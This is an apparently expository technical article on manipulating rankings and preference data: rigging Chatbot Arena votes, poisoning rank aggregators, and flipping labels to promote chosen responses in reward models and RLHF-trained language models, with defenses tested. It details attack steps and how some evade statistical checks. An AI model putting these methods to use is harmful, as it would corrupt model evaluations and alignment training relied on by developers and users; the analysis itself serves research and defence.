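Let $\theta_i$ be the Bradley-Terry score of model $i$. Chatbot Arena fits all scores together by maximum likelihood, counting each win or loss twice and each tie as one win and one loss. It displays the scores on the scale of Elo chess ratings, where a 100-point lead means an expected win rate of 64 percent and a 10-point lead means 51.4 percent. According to *Leaderboard Hacking* (2026), LMArena, which runs the site, still computes its scores this way. True Elo ratings instead give recent matches more weight.

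The rank of a model $t$ is one plus the number of models with higher scores:

$$\text{rank}(t) = 1 + \sum_{k \ne t} \mathbf{1}[\theta_k > \theta_t].$$

The ranking is a step function of the scores. If the top two models have 1,250 and 1,243 points, raising the second by 6 points changes no rank, while raising it by 8 puts it first. An attack can use the score gap as the surrogate, as in the earlier example of 100 comparisons. The same approach works for the set of top $k$ models, which changes only if a model in the set trades places with one outside it. With $M$ models there are at most $k(M-k)$ such pairs, and Huang and colleagues test those with the smallest gaps first.

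### Turning a vote's weight from 1 to 0

To remove vote $n$, they lower its weight $w_n$ from 1 to 0. Let $x_n$ be a vector with 1 in the position of one model in the match, $-1$ in that of its opponent, and 0 elsewhere. Let $y_n = 1$ if the first model won and 0 if it lost, and let $p_n$ be the probability of a win under the fitted scores. Ignoring ties, the scores satisfy

$$\sum_n w_n\,x_n\,(y_n - p_n) = 0.$$

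Implicit differentiation then gives the effect of a vote's weight on the gap between models $a$ and $b$:

$$\frac{\partial(\theta_a - \theta_b)}{\partial w_n} = (e_a - e_b)^\top H^{-1} x_n\,(y_n - p_n), \qquad H = \sum_n p_n(1-p_n)\,x_n x_n^\top.$$

Here $e_a$ has a 1 in position $a$ and 0 elsewhere, and one reference score stays fixed so that $H$ has an inverse. The factor $y_n - p_n$ measures how surprising the result was. If a model had a 95 percent chance of winning, a loss pushes its score down 19 times as hard as a win pushes it up. The inverse Hessian then spreads this push over the whole network of matches. (The formula printed in the paper has an extra factor of $p_n(1-p_n)$, which does not follow from the condition above and would favour votes on close contests over upsets.)

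Huang and colleagues selected votes by this estimate and refitted the scores on a laptop. Checking the top model and the top five in a dataset of about 50,000 votes took less than three minutes.

### Two votes out of 57,477

In an older Chatbot Arena dataset, two OpenAI models, GPT-4-1106-preview and GPT-4-0125-preview, held the top two places. Removing two votes out of 57,477 made them trade places. Both were losses by GPT-4-0125-preview to much weaker models, one on a question about packaging Python code and the other on a request for C++ project ideas. (The paper gives the original order of the two models both ways, but removing losses can only have moved GPT-4-0125-preview up.)

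The table shows how many votes or games Huang and colleagues removed to change first place. They included two sports datasets for comparison.

| Dataset | Judge | Total | Removed | Share |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Chatbot Arena | Human | 57,477 | 2 | 0.003% |
| NBA basketball | | 109,892 | 17 | 0.015% |
| Chatbot Arena | Language model | 49,938 | 9 | 0.018% |
| Vision Arena | Human | 29,845 | 28 | 0.09% |
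| Webdev Arena | Human | 10,501 | 18 | 0.17% |
| Search Arena | Human | 24,469 | 61 | 0.25% |
| MT-bench | Language model | 2,400 | 40 | 1.7% |
| ATP tennis | | 278 | 6 | 2.2% |
| MT-bench | Human | 3,355 | 92 | 2.7% |

When at most 1 percent of the data could be removed, first place held only on MT-bench and in the tennis data. On MT-bench with human judges, removing 92 votes replaced GPT-4 with Claude-v1 in first place. Lower cutoffs in the rankings were often just as easy to change. In the human-judged Chatbot Arena data, changing the top three took 29 removals, changing the top five took three, and changing the top ten or the top twenty took only one.

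Refitting confirmed all of these changes. But the linear estimate can miss votes, so the counts are only upper bounds on the smallest number of removals needed, and removing a better-chosen 1 percent of votes might still change the MT-bench ranking.

The main cause appears to be how close the leading models are. When Huang and colleagues deleted every match of the second-placed model, changing first place required 38 removals instead of 2. Deleting all matches of the models in second to fifth place raised the number to 63, still only about 0.1 percent of the votes. They suggest that MT-bench may be stable because of its 80 carefully designed questions and expert annotators. It also compares only six models, which could explain the stability too, and they did not test these explanations separately. Rankings based on language model judges were not consistently more or less stable than those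 based on human judges.

Removing a few votes can change a ranking even when it accounts for confidence intervals. Chatbot Arena also publishes a ranking in which models share a place if their intervals overlap, and removing 29 votes changed the group in first place. The intervals describe variation under random resampling, which is a much milder test than removing deliberately chosen votes. When Huang and colleagues removed a random 1 percent of each dataset 100 times, the top model never changed in eight of the nine datasets. In the ninth, the human-judged Chatbot Arena data, it stayed first in 77 trials.

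The two decisive votes look like mistakes. When asked to compare the responses, GPT-5.1 favoured the GPT-4 answer both times. However, some upsets are expected under a Bradley-Terry model, and deleting only one model's upset losses biases the ranking in that model's favour.

### Deleting, adding and flipping

Huang and colleagues measured fragility in votes that had already been collected, which is not itself an attack. The ranking can depend on two votes even if every voter was honest. Visitors to a live site can add their own votes but cannot delete other people's. Someone with access to the stored data could also flip votes.

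The fit condition shows how the three operations compare. Suppose a model had a probability $p$ of winning a match. To first order, the push on its score is

- $p$ for deleting a loss,
- $1-p$ for adding a win,
- $1$ for flipping a loss into a win.

Deleting a loss to an equal opponent has the same effect as adding a win against it. If the model should beat the opponent 95 percent of the time, deleting one loss has the same effect as adding 19 wins. Achieving the result of two deletions may therefore take 38 added wins over the same weak opponents, although fewer wins would be enough against stronger ones.

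*A Unified Perturbation Framework for Analyzing Leaderboard Stability and Manipulation* (2026) applies influence scores to both situations and extends them to other goals specific to leaderboards.

### Poisoning the vote counts

An attacker with access to the whole dataset can treat adding, deleting and flipping votes as changes to vote counts. Let $w_{ij}$ be the number of votes for $i$ over $j$. Adding such a vote raises $w_{ij}$ by one, deleting one lowers it by one, and flipping one moves one vote from $w_{ij}$ to $w_{ji}$. Choosing whole-number changes under a budget is a hard integer problem, so one attack relaxes the counts to shares $q_{ij}$ of all votes.

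This attack targets a ranker that fits scores $\theta$ by least squares instead of the Bradley-Terry likelihood. The ranker minimizes $\sum q_{ij}\,r_{ij}^2$, where $q_{ij}$ is the share of votes that prefer $i$ to $j$ and $r_{ij} = 1 - (\theta_i - \theta_j)$ is the error on such a vote. The attacker looks for shares within a distance $\alpha$ of the original ones that make this loss large even after the ranker adjusts its scores. The solution adds weight to each comparison in proportion to $r_{ij}^2$. If $i$ leads $j$ by 0.5, a vote for $i$ has an error of 0.5 and a vote for $j$ an error of 1.5, so the vote for $j$ gains nine times as much weight. With the total number of votes held fixed, this adds votes that contradict the ranking and removes votes that support it. The attacker then multiplies the shares by the total and rounds to whole votes. Rounding to the nearest vote erases any change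 smaller than half a vote.

In a simulation with ten candidates and no mistaken votes, the attack left the order intact up to $\alpha = 0.0001$ and reversed it completely at $\alpha = 0.01$. Randomly adding and deleting 5 percent of the comparisons barely changed the order. But the reversals occurred only once votes against the true order outnumbered votes for it, so they do not show that changing a few votes is enough to reverse a ranking. A larger budget also does not always do more damage. In a dataset of 8,017 judgments about which of two people was older, the correlation between the fitted ranking and true age was 0.69 before the attack. It rose to 0.78 at $\alpha = 0.00001$ and fell to $-0.37$ at $\alpha = 0.0001$.

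The attack disrupts the ranking as a whole but cannot choose a winner. Ma, Xu and colleagues (2022), in *A Tale of HodgeRank and Spectral Method*, designed one that can. The goal "item $i_0$ ranks first" again leads to an integer problem, so they replace it with a condition on the continuous scores:

$$\theta_i \le \theta_{i_0} \quad \text{for every } i.$$

They attack the least-squares ranker and RankCentrality, which scores each item by how often it is visited by a random walk that tends to move from losers to winners. They prove that an attacker with complete information can make either method produce the desired ranking.

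Attackers rarely have such complete information. In *Sequential Manipulation against Rank Aggregation*, Ma, Xu and colleagues (2024) argue that existing methods are impractical because they assume an ideal opportunity and excessive capabilities. They propose an online attack instead. In *Ranking Abuse via Strategic Pairwise Data Perturbations*, Yao, Zheng and Long (2026) study the discrete problem of choosing which votes to change when the ranking is fitted by maximum likelihood, the method Chatbot Arena uses. On synthetic and real election data, their subset search did better than random and greedy choices at small budgets. The ranking changed sharply once the budget passed a low threshold.

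### Rigging votes on Chatbot Arena

An outsider can only add votes, and the site chooses which two models they see and hides the models' names until after they vote. Despite this anonymity, researchers from Google, several universities and the Chatbot Arena team showed in *Exploring and Mitigating Adversarial Manipulation of Voting-Based Leaderboards* (2025) that, for most models, a simple classifier that counted words could tell a target model's responses from those of other models with more than 95 percent accuracy.

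They then simulated an attacker who votes for or against the target whenever the classifier detects it and abstains otherwise. The simulation used historical votes on models from 2024 and assumed the classifier was 95 percent accurate.

| Target and change in rank | Votes cast | Battles entered |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o mini, 4th to 5th | 163 | 10,000 |
| ChatGPT-4o-latest, 1st to 2nd | 557 | 35,000 |
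| Gemini 1.5 Pro (experimental), 2nd to 1st | 696 | 45,000 |
| Claude 3.5 Sonnet, 5th to 1st | 3,127 | 206,000 |

Most of the effort is waiting. In the Gemini case the attacker voted in only about 1.5 percent of the battles they entered.

Min, Pang and colleagues (2025), in *Improving Your Model Ranking on Chatbot Arena by Vote Rigging*, reduced this waste by also using battles that do not include the target. This works because each model's Bradley-Terry score depends on the other models' scores. Suppose the target A and two other models, B and C, are equal, with 100 votes for each pair. By the influence formula, one more win for A over B widens the gap between them by 0.0133. A win for C over B lowers B's score and widens the gap between A and B by 0.0067, half as much.

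In the stronger attack, the attacker has the historical votes and compares four options in each battle: a vote for either model, a tie, or an abstention. The attacker picks the one that most improves the target's score relative to the model directly above it. This requires no derivative because the effects of all four options can be calculated directly. The other attack needs only the public scores. It approximates the effect of each option with an Elo update, and replaces the target's rank with the sum of its predicted win rates against the two models in the battle. A win rate changes fastest when two scores are close, so this surrogate gives more weight to rivals with scores near the target's and little to distant models, which are unlikely to change places with it in the ranking.

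Min and colleagues tested the attacks on about 1.7 million historical votes for 129 models. When the attacker knew every model's identity, entering 20,000 battles raised a target by about ten places on average, compared with about four if the attacker voted only in battles that included the target. The attacks still raised the target five or six places when the site never showed it. Another 100,000 honest votes cast at the same time reduced the gain by about one place.

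The paper's abstract mentions only hundreds of rigged votes, but ten places for 20,000 votes is an average of 2,000 per place. The targets in these tests started, on average, around 92nd place, so the results are weak evidence of how easily an attacker could take first place. The two studies also count votes differently, since Min and colleagues count every battle as a vote.

A more realistic simulation used 25 models and about 23,000 historical votes. The attacker had to identify the models with a classifier, which was right about 79 percent of the time on new prompts. The stronger attack raised the target model by five places on average, and the one based on public scores raised it by three.

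### The operators' countermeasures

Both teams ran their voting attacks only in simulation and warned the leaderboard's operators in August and September 2024. As of January 2025, the operators knew of no attempt to manipulate the real leaderboard.

They already had bot protection, vote limits and checks for malicious users, and they discarded votes if a response revealed the model's name. After the warning, they began adding logins and another bot test. The scores are just as sensitive as before, but these measures make it harder to enter tens of thousands of battles. If each account could enter 100 battles a day, the 45,000 battles in the Gemini example would take 450 account-days.

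Statistical checks worked less reliably. Min and colleagues found that suspending users who repeat the same choice too often removed about 80 percent of the gain from an attacker who always abstains when the target is absent. A test that compares a user's votes with normal voting patterns detected the stronger attack, but missed most cases when the attacker cast about a fifth of their votes honestly. The attack based on public scores was hard to detect even without honest votes mixed in.

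They also tried discarding votes against a clear favourite. With the cutoff at an expected win rate of 70 percent, the two attacks still gained six and seven places, compared with ten and nine with a 90 percent cutoff. This filter also distorts the ranking when voting is honest, because it removes genuine upsets and so makes the favourites look stronger than they are. *Leaderboard Hacking* proposes further defenses, but argues that even an honestly run leaderboard remains vulnerable as long as it relies on the Bradley-Terry model.

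### Rankers with continuous inputs

An image search system ranks pictures with a trained network instead of votes. The network converts each image into a vector, and the system sorts the candidates by their distance $d$ from the query image. An attacker can change the pixels slightly without changing the network, so only the output order is discrete.

Zhou, Niu and colleagues (2020), in *Adversarial Ranking Attack and Defense*, write the order they want as a set of inequalities. To place candidate $c$ above the other candidates $x$ for a query $q$, the attacker needs $d(q,c) < d(q,x)$ for each $x$. A smooth ranking loss adds up the violations:

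$$\sum_x \max\big(0,\; d(q,c) - d(q,x)\big).$$

This loss resembles the triplet loss, a standard objective for training such networks to place similar images close together and different ones far apart. It is differentiable except where two candidates tie, so the attacker can lower it by projected gradient descent on the pixels without rounding a relaxed label or vote. Each term drops to zero once its inequality holds, so the attacker gains nothing by pushing an already beaten candidate further down, unlike with the average-score surrogate that Wu and colleagues use for reward models.

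Zhou and colleagues raised or lowered the ranks of chosen candidates by changing either the candidate image or the query. Their defense improved robustness only moderately. An extended version, *Adversarial Attack and Defense in Deep Ranking* (2021), adds a defense that trains the network to stop an attack from pulling the vectors of matching and non-matching images together. This defense protected significantly better in tests on five image datasets.

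## Flipping preferences to distort a learned reward model

A reward model computes an outcome's score from its features, such as the words of a response or the frames of a video game, whereas a leaderboard gives each model a separate score. Flipping one comparison therefore shifts the scores of all outcomes with similar features, including outcomes that no annotator compared. This gives the attacker many more useful comparisons to choose from than on a leaderboard, but makes the effect of each flip harder to predict.

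In 2024 Wu and colleagues tested such attacks on reward models for simulated robots, Atari games, product reviews and a language model. They published the work at the IEEE Symposium on Security and Privacy in 2025.

### Promotion and demotion

In a promotion attack, the attacker wants the reward model to score a target outcome $c$ at least as high as a randomly drawn outcome $x$, with the highest possible probability:

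$$\max_{\delta}\; \Pr_x\big[R_{\theta(\delta)}(c) \ge R_{\theta(\delta)}(x)\big] \quad \text{subject to} \quad \sum_i |\delta_i| \le K.$$

Here $\delta_i \in \{-1, 0, 1\}$ is the change to preference label $o_i$, and $\theta(\delta)$ are the parameters learned from the changed labels. A demotion attack instead aims to push the target below other outcomes. The success rate of a promotion attack is the probability in the formula. An attacker with several targets adds up their probabilities.

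The attacker can change labels but not the outcomes, which the data collector normally chooses in advance. Wu and colleagues imagine attackers who sign up as crowdworkers, bribe existing annotators, or infect annotators' devices with malware that submits false answers. Each method takes money or effort, which is why the attacker has a budget $K$.

In the most favourable case, the attacker knows the network's architecture and the whole dataset. In other tests, the attacker fully knows only one of these. An attacker who sees only part of the data can flip only the labels in that part. The attacker never knows the victim network's random initialization.

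The attacker also wants the reward model's accuracy on held-out comparisons to stay nearly the same. Wu and colleagues check this afterwards instead of including it in the objective. They argue that even a drop of more than 10 percent does not necessarily make a dataset look suspicious, because people often disagree about preferences.

An attacker cannot evaluate the probability over all possible outcomes, so they count successes on $N$ sampled outcomes. Wu and colleagues prove that this substitution costs at most $\epsilon$ in success probability, with confidence $1-\gamma$, if

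$$N > \frac{64}{\epsilon^2}\Big(2(d+1)\ln\frac{12}{\epsilon} + \ln\frac{4}{\gamma}\Big),$$

where $d$ is the dimension of the space of reward functions. For $d = 20$, $\epsilon = 0.1$ and $\gamma = 0.05$, the attacker needs about 1.3 million outcomes, far more than any of the datasets contained. The proof also assumes that the reward functions form a vector space. This holds for linear models but not for neural networks of a fixed size, so the evidence for attacks on networks comes from the experiments.

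### From relaxed labels to flips

In place of the number of outcomes that the target beats, the attacker maximizes the smooth surrogate

$$U(\delta) = R_{\theta(\delta)}(c) - \frac1N\sum_{i=1}^N R_{\theta(\delta)}(x_i),$$

the target's reward minus the average reward. They relax each $\delta_i$ to any value between $-1$ and $1$ and obtain the gradient of $U$ by implicit differentiation.

A linear reward model $R_\theta(x) = \theta^\top\phi(x)$ shows what this gradient favours. Suppose $x_i$ beat $y_i$ in comparison $i$, and let $\bar\phi$ be the average feature vector. The estimated gain from flipping the label is

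$$g_i = \big(\phi(c) - \bar\phi\big)^\top H^{-1}\big(\phi(y_i) - \phi(x_i)\big).$$

The first bracket describes how the target differs from the average outcome. A flip helps most when the loser shares these differences and the winner has the opposite ones.

The paper contains two versions of the attack. In the text, the attacker takes a sequence of gradient steps with relaxed labels from each of several random initializations of the network. They then average the relaxed changes across initializations and round the $K$ largest to full flips.

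As printed, Algorithm 1 takes only one gradient step per initialization. The attacker normalizes the gradient, multiplies it by a step size and clips each entry so that the label stays between 0 and 1. The attacker then averages each label's entry over all initializations and flips the $K$ labels with the largest averages.

With a single small step, the printed version amounts to sorting the labels by their average gradient. Clipping removes the flips that would hurt the attacker, since labels cannot go below 0 or above 1. Averaging favours flips that help from many starting points, which is useful when the attacker does not know the victim's starting point. But a single step cannot account for the change in curvature as the labels move, which is why the estimate in the example of 100 comparisons was too low, at 18 flips instead of 21. Algorithm 1 also includes no training before the gradient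 step, although the implicit formula is valid only where the training gradient is zero.

### Three ways around the Hessian

For product reviews, the reward model was a network that took BERT text embeddings as input and had a layer of 1,024 units. If each embedding has 768 numbers, the standard size for BERT, and the network has only one hidden layer, it has about 788,000 parameters. Its Hessian then has $6.2 \times 10^{11}$ entries and takes up 2.5 terabytes at four bytes per entry.

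One of the three remedies Wu and colleagues tried was the conjugate gradient method, an iterative solver that avoids storing the Hessian, but a single attack with it took about 5 hours on the reviews and about 12 hours per random seed on the Atari games.

Another remedy is to train a reward model on the clean data and use its internal embedding of each outcome as a shorter input. The attacker then needs only a small network on top of the embedding. This approach treats the embedding as fixed, although training on poisoned labels would change it too.

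The last remedy is principal component analysis (PCA), which finds the directions in which the inputs vary most. The attacker keeps 20 of these directions and computes the flips for a small proxy network. The proxy for the review data has 32 hidden units and about 700 parameters, so its Hessian takes up 2 megabytes. Because the victim's network differs from the proxy, the attack works only if the flips transfer to it. On the Atari games, PCA was still the best of the gradient methods and clearly beat the learned embedding, which surprised Wu and colleagues.

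### Flipping the pairs nearest the target

The rival approach, rank-by-distance, needs no gradient through training. To promote a target, the attacker flips the $K$ comparisons whose losing outcome is closest to it, so that outcomes resembling the target now win. To demote a target, the attacker flips the $K$ comparisons whose winning outcome is closest to it.

Wu and colleagues measure distance between the raw inputs, between their embeddings in a reward model trained on clean data, or between their rewards. The reward version can match outcomes that have nothing else in common. When the target is the lowest-scoring outcome, this version flips the comparisons that other low-scoring outcomes lost. The raw-input version requires no model, and a malicious annotator could apply it by eye.

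Unlike the linear formula for $g_i$, rank-by-distance ignores the winner and the curvature. Suppose outcomes have a single feature, the average outcome is at 0, the target is at 2 and the curvature is 1. In one comparison, an outcome at 2 lost to one at 1.8, so the estimated gain from a flip is $2 \times 0.2 = 0.4$. In another, an outcome at 1 lost to one at $-1$, so the estimated gain is $2 \times 2 = 4$. Rank-by-distance ranks the first comparison higher because its loser is identical to the target, although the estimated gain from flipping the second is ten times as large.

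A neural network can learn a high reward for a small region around the target without changing its scores elsewhere, so comparisons near the target may matter more than the linear formula suggests.

### Robots, games and product reviews

In these three domains, the comparisons came from known rewards or ratings, not from annotators. For the robots, Wu and colleagues generated 1,250 pairs of 30-step movements in the MuJoCo physics simulator and labelled the movement with the higher simulated reward in each pair as the winner. They made the 4,500 training pairs in the review data by comparing the ratings of Amazon home and kitchen products.

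The attacks used the hardest targets, promoting the outcome that the clean model scored lowest and demoting the one it scored highest. The table shows promotion results averaged over five runs. Budgets are shares of the training comparisons.

| Task | Reward model | Better attack | Success rate of the best attack |
|---|---|---|---|
| Hopper robot | Small network | Gradient | Over 60% at a 5% budget, about 90% at 10% |
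| Reacher and Walker robots | Small network | Gradient | Just over 50% at 10% |
| Atari games | Network on images | About equal | Nearly 50% at 5% |
| Product reviews | Network | Distance | 60–70% at 1%, 100% at 5% |
| Product reviews | Linear | Gradient, slightly | 100% at 10% |

In the robot experiments, the gradient-based attack beat rank-by-distance only at larger budgets. The two did about equally well when flipping 1 to 5 percent of the preferences. Both had far more effect than random flips. Wu and colleagues described reward learning as "quite robust" to random flips in an earlier version of their paper.

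Demotion was somewhat easier than promotion on the robots. For Hopper, rank-by-distance succeeded almost every time with a budget of 1 percent, or about 12 flips. It also beat the gradient methods in nearly all the Atari demotion tests.

The review data allow the cleanest comparison of model types. The linear model was slightly less accurate than the network on test data (91.5 versus 92.3 percent), but the attacker needed 450 flips to reach complete success against it, compared with 225 against the network. The network fitted its training labels perfectly, whereas the linear model fitted only 92.3 percent of them. Because the network can fit every label, it can also fit the flipped ones, which may explain both its greater vulnerability and the success of flipping nearby pairs.

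Training the reward model before computing the gradient made the attack almost completely ineffective on the robots but improved it on the linear model. Wu and colleagues attribute the failure to uncertainty about the victim's initialization. The linear result fits this explanation. The loss of a linear reward model is convex, so training runs from different starting points should reach nearly the same predictions, and an attacker who trains first should compute the gradient on a model whose predictions nearly match the victim's.

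Hiding the architecture from the attacker made almost no difference on the robots. Hiding more of the data reduced the attack's success on both the robots and the games, but relatively slowly. Test accuracy fell only slightly in all three domains, particularly at small budgets, so a routine accuracy check would probably not reveal the attack.

The comparisons between gradient-based and distance-based attacks use the best version of each, picked after seeing the results. The best version varied even between similar tasks. For example, distance between raw pixels was the worst of the three measures in the game Breakout and the best in Qbert. An attacker who had to choose one method in advance would on average do worse than the results in the table.

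### Ninety flips in a language model's preference data

The final target was a reward model built on LLaMA-7B, a 2023 language model. Wu and colleagues trained it on PKU-SafeRLHF-30k, a dataset of about 30,000 response pairs, using the labels that mark which response is less harmful. They tested only rank-by-distance because gradient methods did not scale to a network of this size.

With 0.3 percent of the labels flipped (about 90 labels), the best attack succeeded 100 percent of the time for both promotion and demotion. Distances between embeddings and between rewards worked about equally well, and test accuracy barely fell. However, the experiment was run only once because of the computation it required. *SAFER* (2025) attributes the 0.3 percent figure to both gradient-based and distance-based poisoning, but only the distance methods produced it.

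Random errors do much less damage. *Aligning to Illusions* (2026) swapped random preference labels in another dataset and measured the average gap between the rewards of preferred and rejected responses. Swapping 16 percent of the labels halved this gap for a model with 86 million parameters, while a model with 2 billion required 33 percent. The ratio between these figures and those of Wu and colleagues does not measure the benefit of choosing flips well, because these figures describe the model's overall quality, whereas Wu and colleagues changed the standing of one chosen response.

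Wu and colleagues attribute the attack's efficiency to the dataset's limited set of prompts and responses. The same responses appear in several comparisons, and many others are similar. They cite *BeaverTails* (Ji, Liu and colleagues, 2023) as the source of the dataset. *BeaverTails* describes building such data by having a small language model, Alpaca-7B, answer provocative questions, usually three times each. The smaller of its two releases has 30,207 responses and 30,144 harmlessness comparisons, so a response appears in two comparisons on average. If the attacked dataset has the same structure, an attacker can reverse all the direct evidence about a typical target with two flips and use the other 88 flips on responses that resemble it.

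Because a reward model matters mainly for the policy that developers train against it, Wu and colleagues ran RLHF with the poisoned reward model and measured how often the resulting policy chose the target response to a prompt. Without an attack, the policy chose that response less than 1 percent of the time.

| Labels flipped | Policy chooses the target response |
|---|---|
| 1% | 93% |
| 3% | 93.5% |
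| 5% | 99% |

The attack still worked after the second round of training, though it was slightly less effective. The smallest budget in this test was about 300 flips, more than three times the 90 that were enough against the reward model, so the test does not show whether 90 flips would change the policy. The target was also a randomly chosen response instead of the lowest-scoring one, which probably made the task easier.

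Other attacks on preference data target a general habit instead of a particular response. RankPoison, from *On the Exploitability of Reinforcement Learning with Human Feedback*, makes a model give longer answers. In *POISONBENCH*, Fu, Sharma and colleagues tested 22 language models on poisoned preference data and found that larger models are not always more resilient, so the age and small size of LLaMA-7B are not enough reason to dismiss the result. In *Cost-Minimized Label-Flipping Poisoning Attack to LLM Alignment*, Kusaka, Saito and colleagues (2025) have since shown how an attacker can take an existing attack and reduce its number of flips.

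### Four defenses against flipped preferences

Wu and colleagues tested four defenses that other researchers had developed for classification or regression:

- The spectral defense looks for examples whose internal representations are outliers and removes them. For text, they joined the embeddings of the two outcomes, winner first, and searched for unusual pairs.
- Meta-Sift repeatedly trains and evaluates models to find a clean subset of the data.
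- The loss-outlier defense trains a model on all the data, removes the examples with the highest loss and trains again. The defender removed 1.5 times as many examples as the attacker had flipped.
- ALIBI adds random noise to every label and estimates the original labels during training.

The spectral and loss-outlier defenses had little effect in most cases on the robot and review tasks. On the games, the loss-outlier defense typically worked about as well as ALIBI, though neither helped much at a 10 percent budget. Wu and colleagues do not discuss Meta-Sift's results separately, and they left it out of the language model test because it requires repeated training runs.

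The loss-outlier defense is weak against flips in one neighbourhood. If the network learns the flipped labels before the defender checks the losses, those labels have low loss and the defender removes honest comparisons instead. The defense failed even though the defender knew the attacker's budget, which a real defender would have to guess.

ALIBI was the most effective defense overall. It helped considerably on Hopper and Walker but not on Reacher. On the review data, with 10 percent of the labels flipped, it reduced the attack's success rate from 100 percent to about 60 percent for promotion and about 40 percent for demotion. On the language model data, with 0.3 percent of the labels flipped, ALIBI, the spectral defense and the loss-outlier defense all had no effect.

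*Antipodes of Label Differential Privacy* (Malek, Mironov and colleagues, 2021) introduces ALIBI, a method for keeping labels private. ALIBI represents a label as a vector with a 1 for the correct class and 0 elsewhere, and adds Laplace noise of scale $\lambda$ to each entry. During training, it uses Bayes' rule to combine this noisy label with the model's current prediction, and trains the model on the resulting probabilities, which become better estimates of the label as the model improves.

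This can correct a single flipped preference, for example. If $\lambda = 1$ and the noise is zero, the label favours the false preference by $e^2$, or about 7.4 to 1. If the model has learned from other comparisons to give the true preference a probability of 95 percent, it favours that preference by 19 to 1. The combined odds are about 2.6 to 1 in favour of the true preference, so the model trains on a probability of 72 percent for it.

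The correction fails if the model's own prediction is not confident. If it predicts 50 percent, the flipped label keeps a probability of 88 percent. An attacker who flips all the comparisons around a target removes the evidence from which the model would have learned the correct preference. This probably explains why ALIBI failed on the language model data, where a small number of flips could cover the comparisons around the target.

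ALIBI's privacy guarantee does not help here either. At this noise level, changing one label changes the probability of any particular trained model by a factor of at most $e^2$. For 90 labels, the limit is $e^{180}$, or about $10^{78}$, which is too large to provide any meaningful protection.

None of the attacks in these tests was adapted to the defenses, so an attacker who knew the defense might do even better. Yang, Xu and Lai (2026) write in *Robust Direct Preference Optimization under Preference Label-Flip Attacks* that most later work on robust preference training has also dealt with random noise or shifts in the data. They developed a defense for DPO against deliberately chosen flips.

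### Four annotators out of seventy

Wu and colleagues argue that an attacker could control enough labels, because the larger BeaverTails release contains about 330,000 question-answer pairs from only 70 annotators. If all annotators did equal work, four malicious ones would control 5.7 percent of the data. Even one would control 1.4 percent, nearly five times the share that sufficed in the language model experiment.

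The attack assumes that the attacker can choose freely among all comparisons, but annotators judge only the ones they receive. Ji and colleagues collected 361,903 harmlessness comparisons for 99,734 unique responses, or about 7.3 comparisons per response. With random assignment, four of the 70 annotators would together judge, on average, only 0.4 comparisons involving a given target response, so they would have to rely mostly on comparisons involving similar responses. The closest experiments used partial data and covered only the robots and games.

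Ji and colleagues also had a quality control team re-evaluate the annotations. Such checks could catch a careless attacker, but honest annotators agreed on which response was less harmful only 60.9 percent of the time, so disagreement over a label is weak evidence that the annotator was malicious.

An attacker who runs the training service can change the preference data directly. *LLM Misalignment via Adversarial RLHF Platforms* (2025) describes a malicious platform that finds the comparisons on a chosen topic in a customer's dataset and flips some or all of them before training the reward model.

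Wu and colleagues recommend employing many annotators, giving each a small part of the data, and taking a majority vote over many judgments of the same pair. A majority vote protects this kind of data only if each pair gets enough votes for the weak consensus among honest annotators to outweigh a few attackers. With three randomly assigned annotators per comparison and four attackers among 70, the attackers hold at least two of the votes on only 0.7 percent of comparisons. They hold exactly one on another 15.7 percent, and the two honest annotators disagree on 39 percent of those, which leaves the attacker with the deciding vote. The attackers therefore decide nearly 7 percent of all comparisons, slightly more than the 5.7 percent they would control with one annotator per comparison.

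### Estimating influence in an eight-billion-parameter model

The Hessian no longer rules out gradient estimates for reward models of this size. Min, Lee and colleagues (2025), in *Understanding Impact of Human Feedback via Influence Functions*, computed approximate influence estimates for a reward model based on Llama-3-8B. They trained only 42 million added parameters and left the rest of the language model fixed. With $v_j$ for the loss gradient of training comparison $j$, they used the approximation

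$$H^{-1} \approx \frac{1}{n\lambda}\sum_{j=1}^n\left(I - \frac{v_j v_j^\top}{\lambda + v_j^\top v_j}\right).$$

Each term is the exact inverse of the matrix $v_jv_j^\top + \lambda I$, so the method requires only inner products between gradients. The error arises because the method averages these inverses, when it should average the matrices first and then invert the result. For a one-parameter model with $\lambda = 1$ and two comparisons whose squared gradients are 0 and 8, the correct inverse is $1/(4+1) = 0.2$, but averaging the separate inverses gives $(1 + 1/9)/2 = 0.56$.

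They also compressed each gradient from 160 megabytes to 256 kilobytes while roughly preserving inner products. For 100,000 comparisons, the compression took 11.1 hours, and the influence estimates then took 92 seconds.

One study flipped preference labels to test a method for finding bad ones. In one set of 15,000 comparisons, it flipped 6.6 percent of the labels to favour longer responses, and in another set of the same size, it flipped 4.2 percent to favour flattering ones. The method ranked a flipped label as more harmful than an unflipped one 80 percent of the time for length and 71 percent for flattery, compared with about 60 percent for other scoring methods. On the original human labels, a survey found errors in 47 of the 100 comparisons the method scored as most harmful, and in 13 of 100 random ones.

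An attacker could use the same calculation to choose which preferences to flip by replacing the validation loss with the target's reward, although Min and colleagues did not test this. A defender needs to know more than the attacker, because the method compares the training data with trusted examples chosen to expose a particular bias, such as good short responses for finding a preference for length. As few as 50 examples were enough, but using examples from a different dataset lowered the score for length from 80 to 62 percent. To defend against a promotion attack, the defender would need trusted comparisons close to the target without knowing which response the attacker has chosen.

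## Selecting preference pairs by score in language model training

Before influence estimates became practical for large reward models, researchers attacked language model training with a method that needed less compute. They scored each preference pair once, using either a model trained on clean data or the text alone, and flipped the highest-scoring pairs. The search requires no retraining, but the attacker never checks how well the chosen flips work together.

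### RankPoison's three steps

Wang, Wu and colleagues (2023), in *RLHFPoison*, designed the RankPoison attack to make a chatbot give longer answers. Providers usually charge by the token, so longer answers cost somebody money. The chatbot should still refuse harmful requests, because a drop in safety would give the attack away. The attacker can see the whole preference dataset but can only flip labels, in three steps:

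1. Keep the pairs in which the annotator preferred the shorter response. Flipping any other pair would reward brevity.
2. Among these, keep the pairs whose flip changes the loss of a clean reward model least, up to 25 percent of the training data.
3. Among these, flip the pairs with the largest difference in length, up to the budget of 5 percent of the data.

The quality filter in step 2 is simpler than it sounds. With $d = R(x,y_w) - R(x,y_l)$ for the clean model's reward gap, the change in loss is

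$$\big|-\log\sigma(d) + \log\sigma(-d)\big| = \left|\log\frac{\sigma(-d)}{\sigma(d)}\right| = \big|\log e^{-d}\big| = |d|.$$

So the filter keeps pairs whose responses the clean model scores as about equally safe. A pair with a score gap of 0.2, which means the model assigns the preference a probability of 55 percent, will probably pass, while a pair with a gap of 4, or 98 percent, probably will not.

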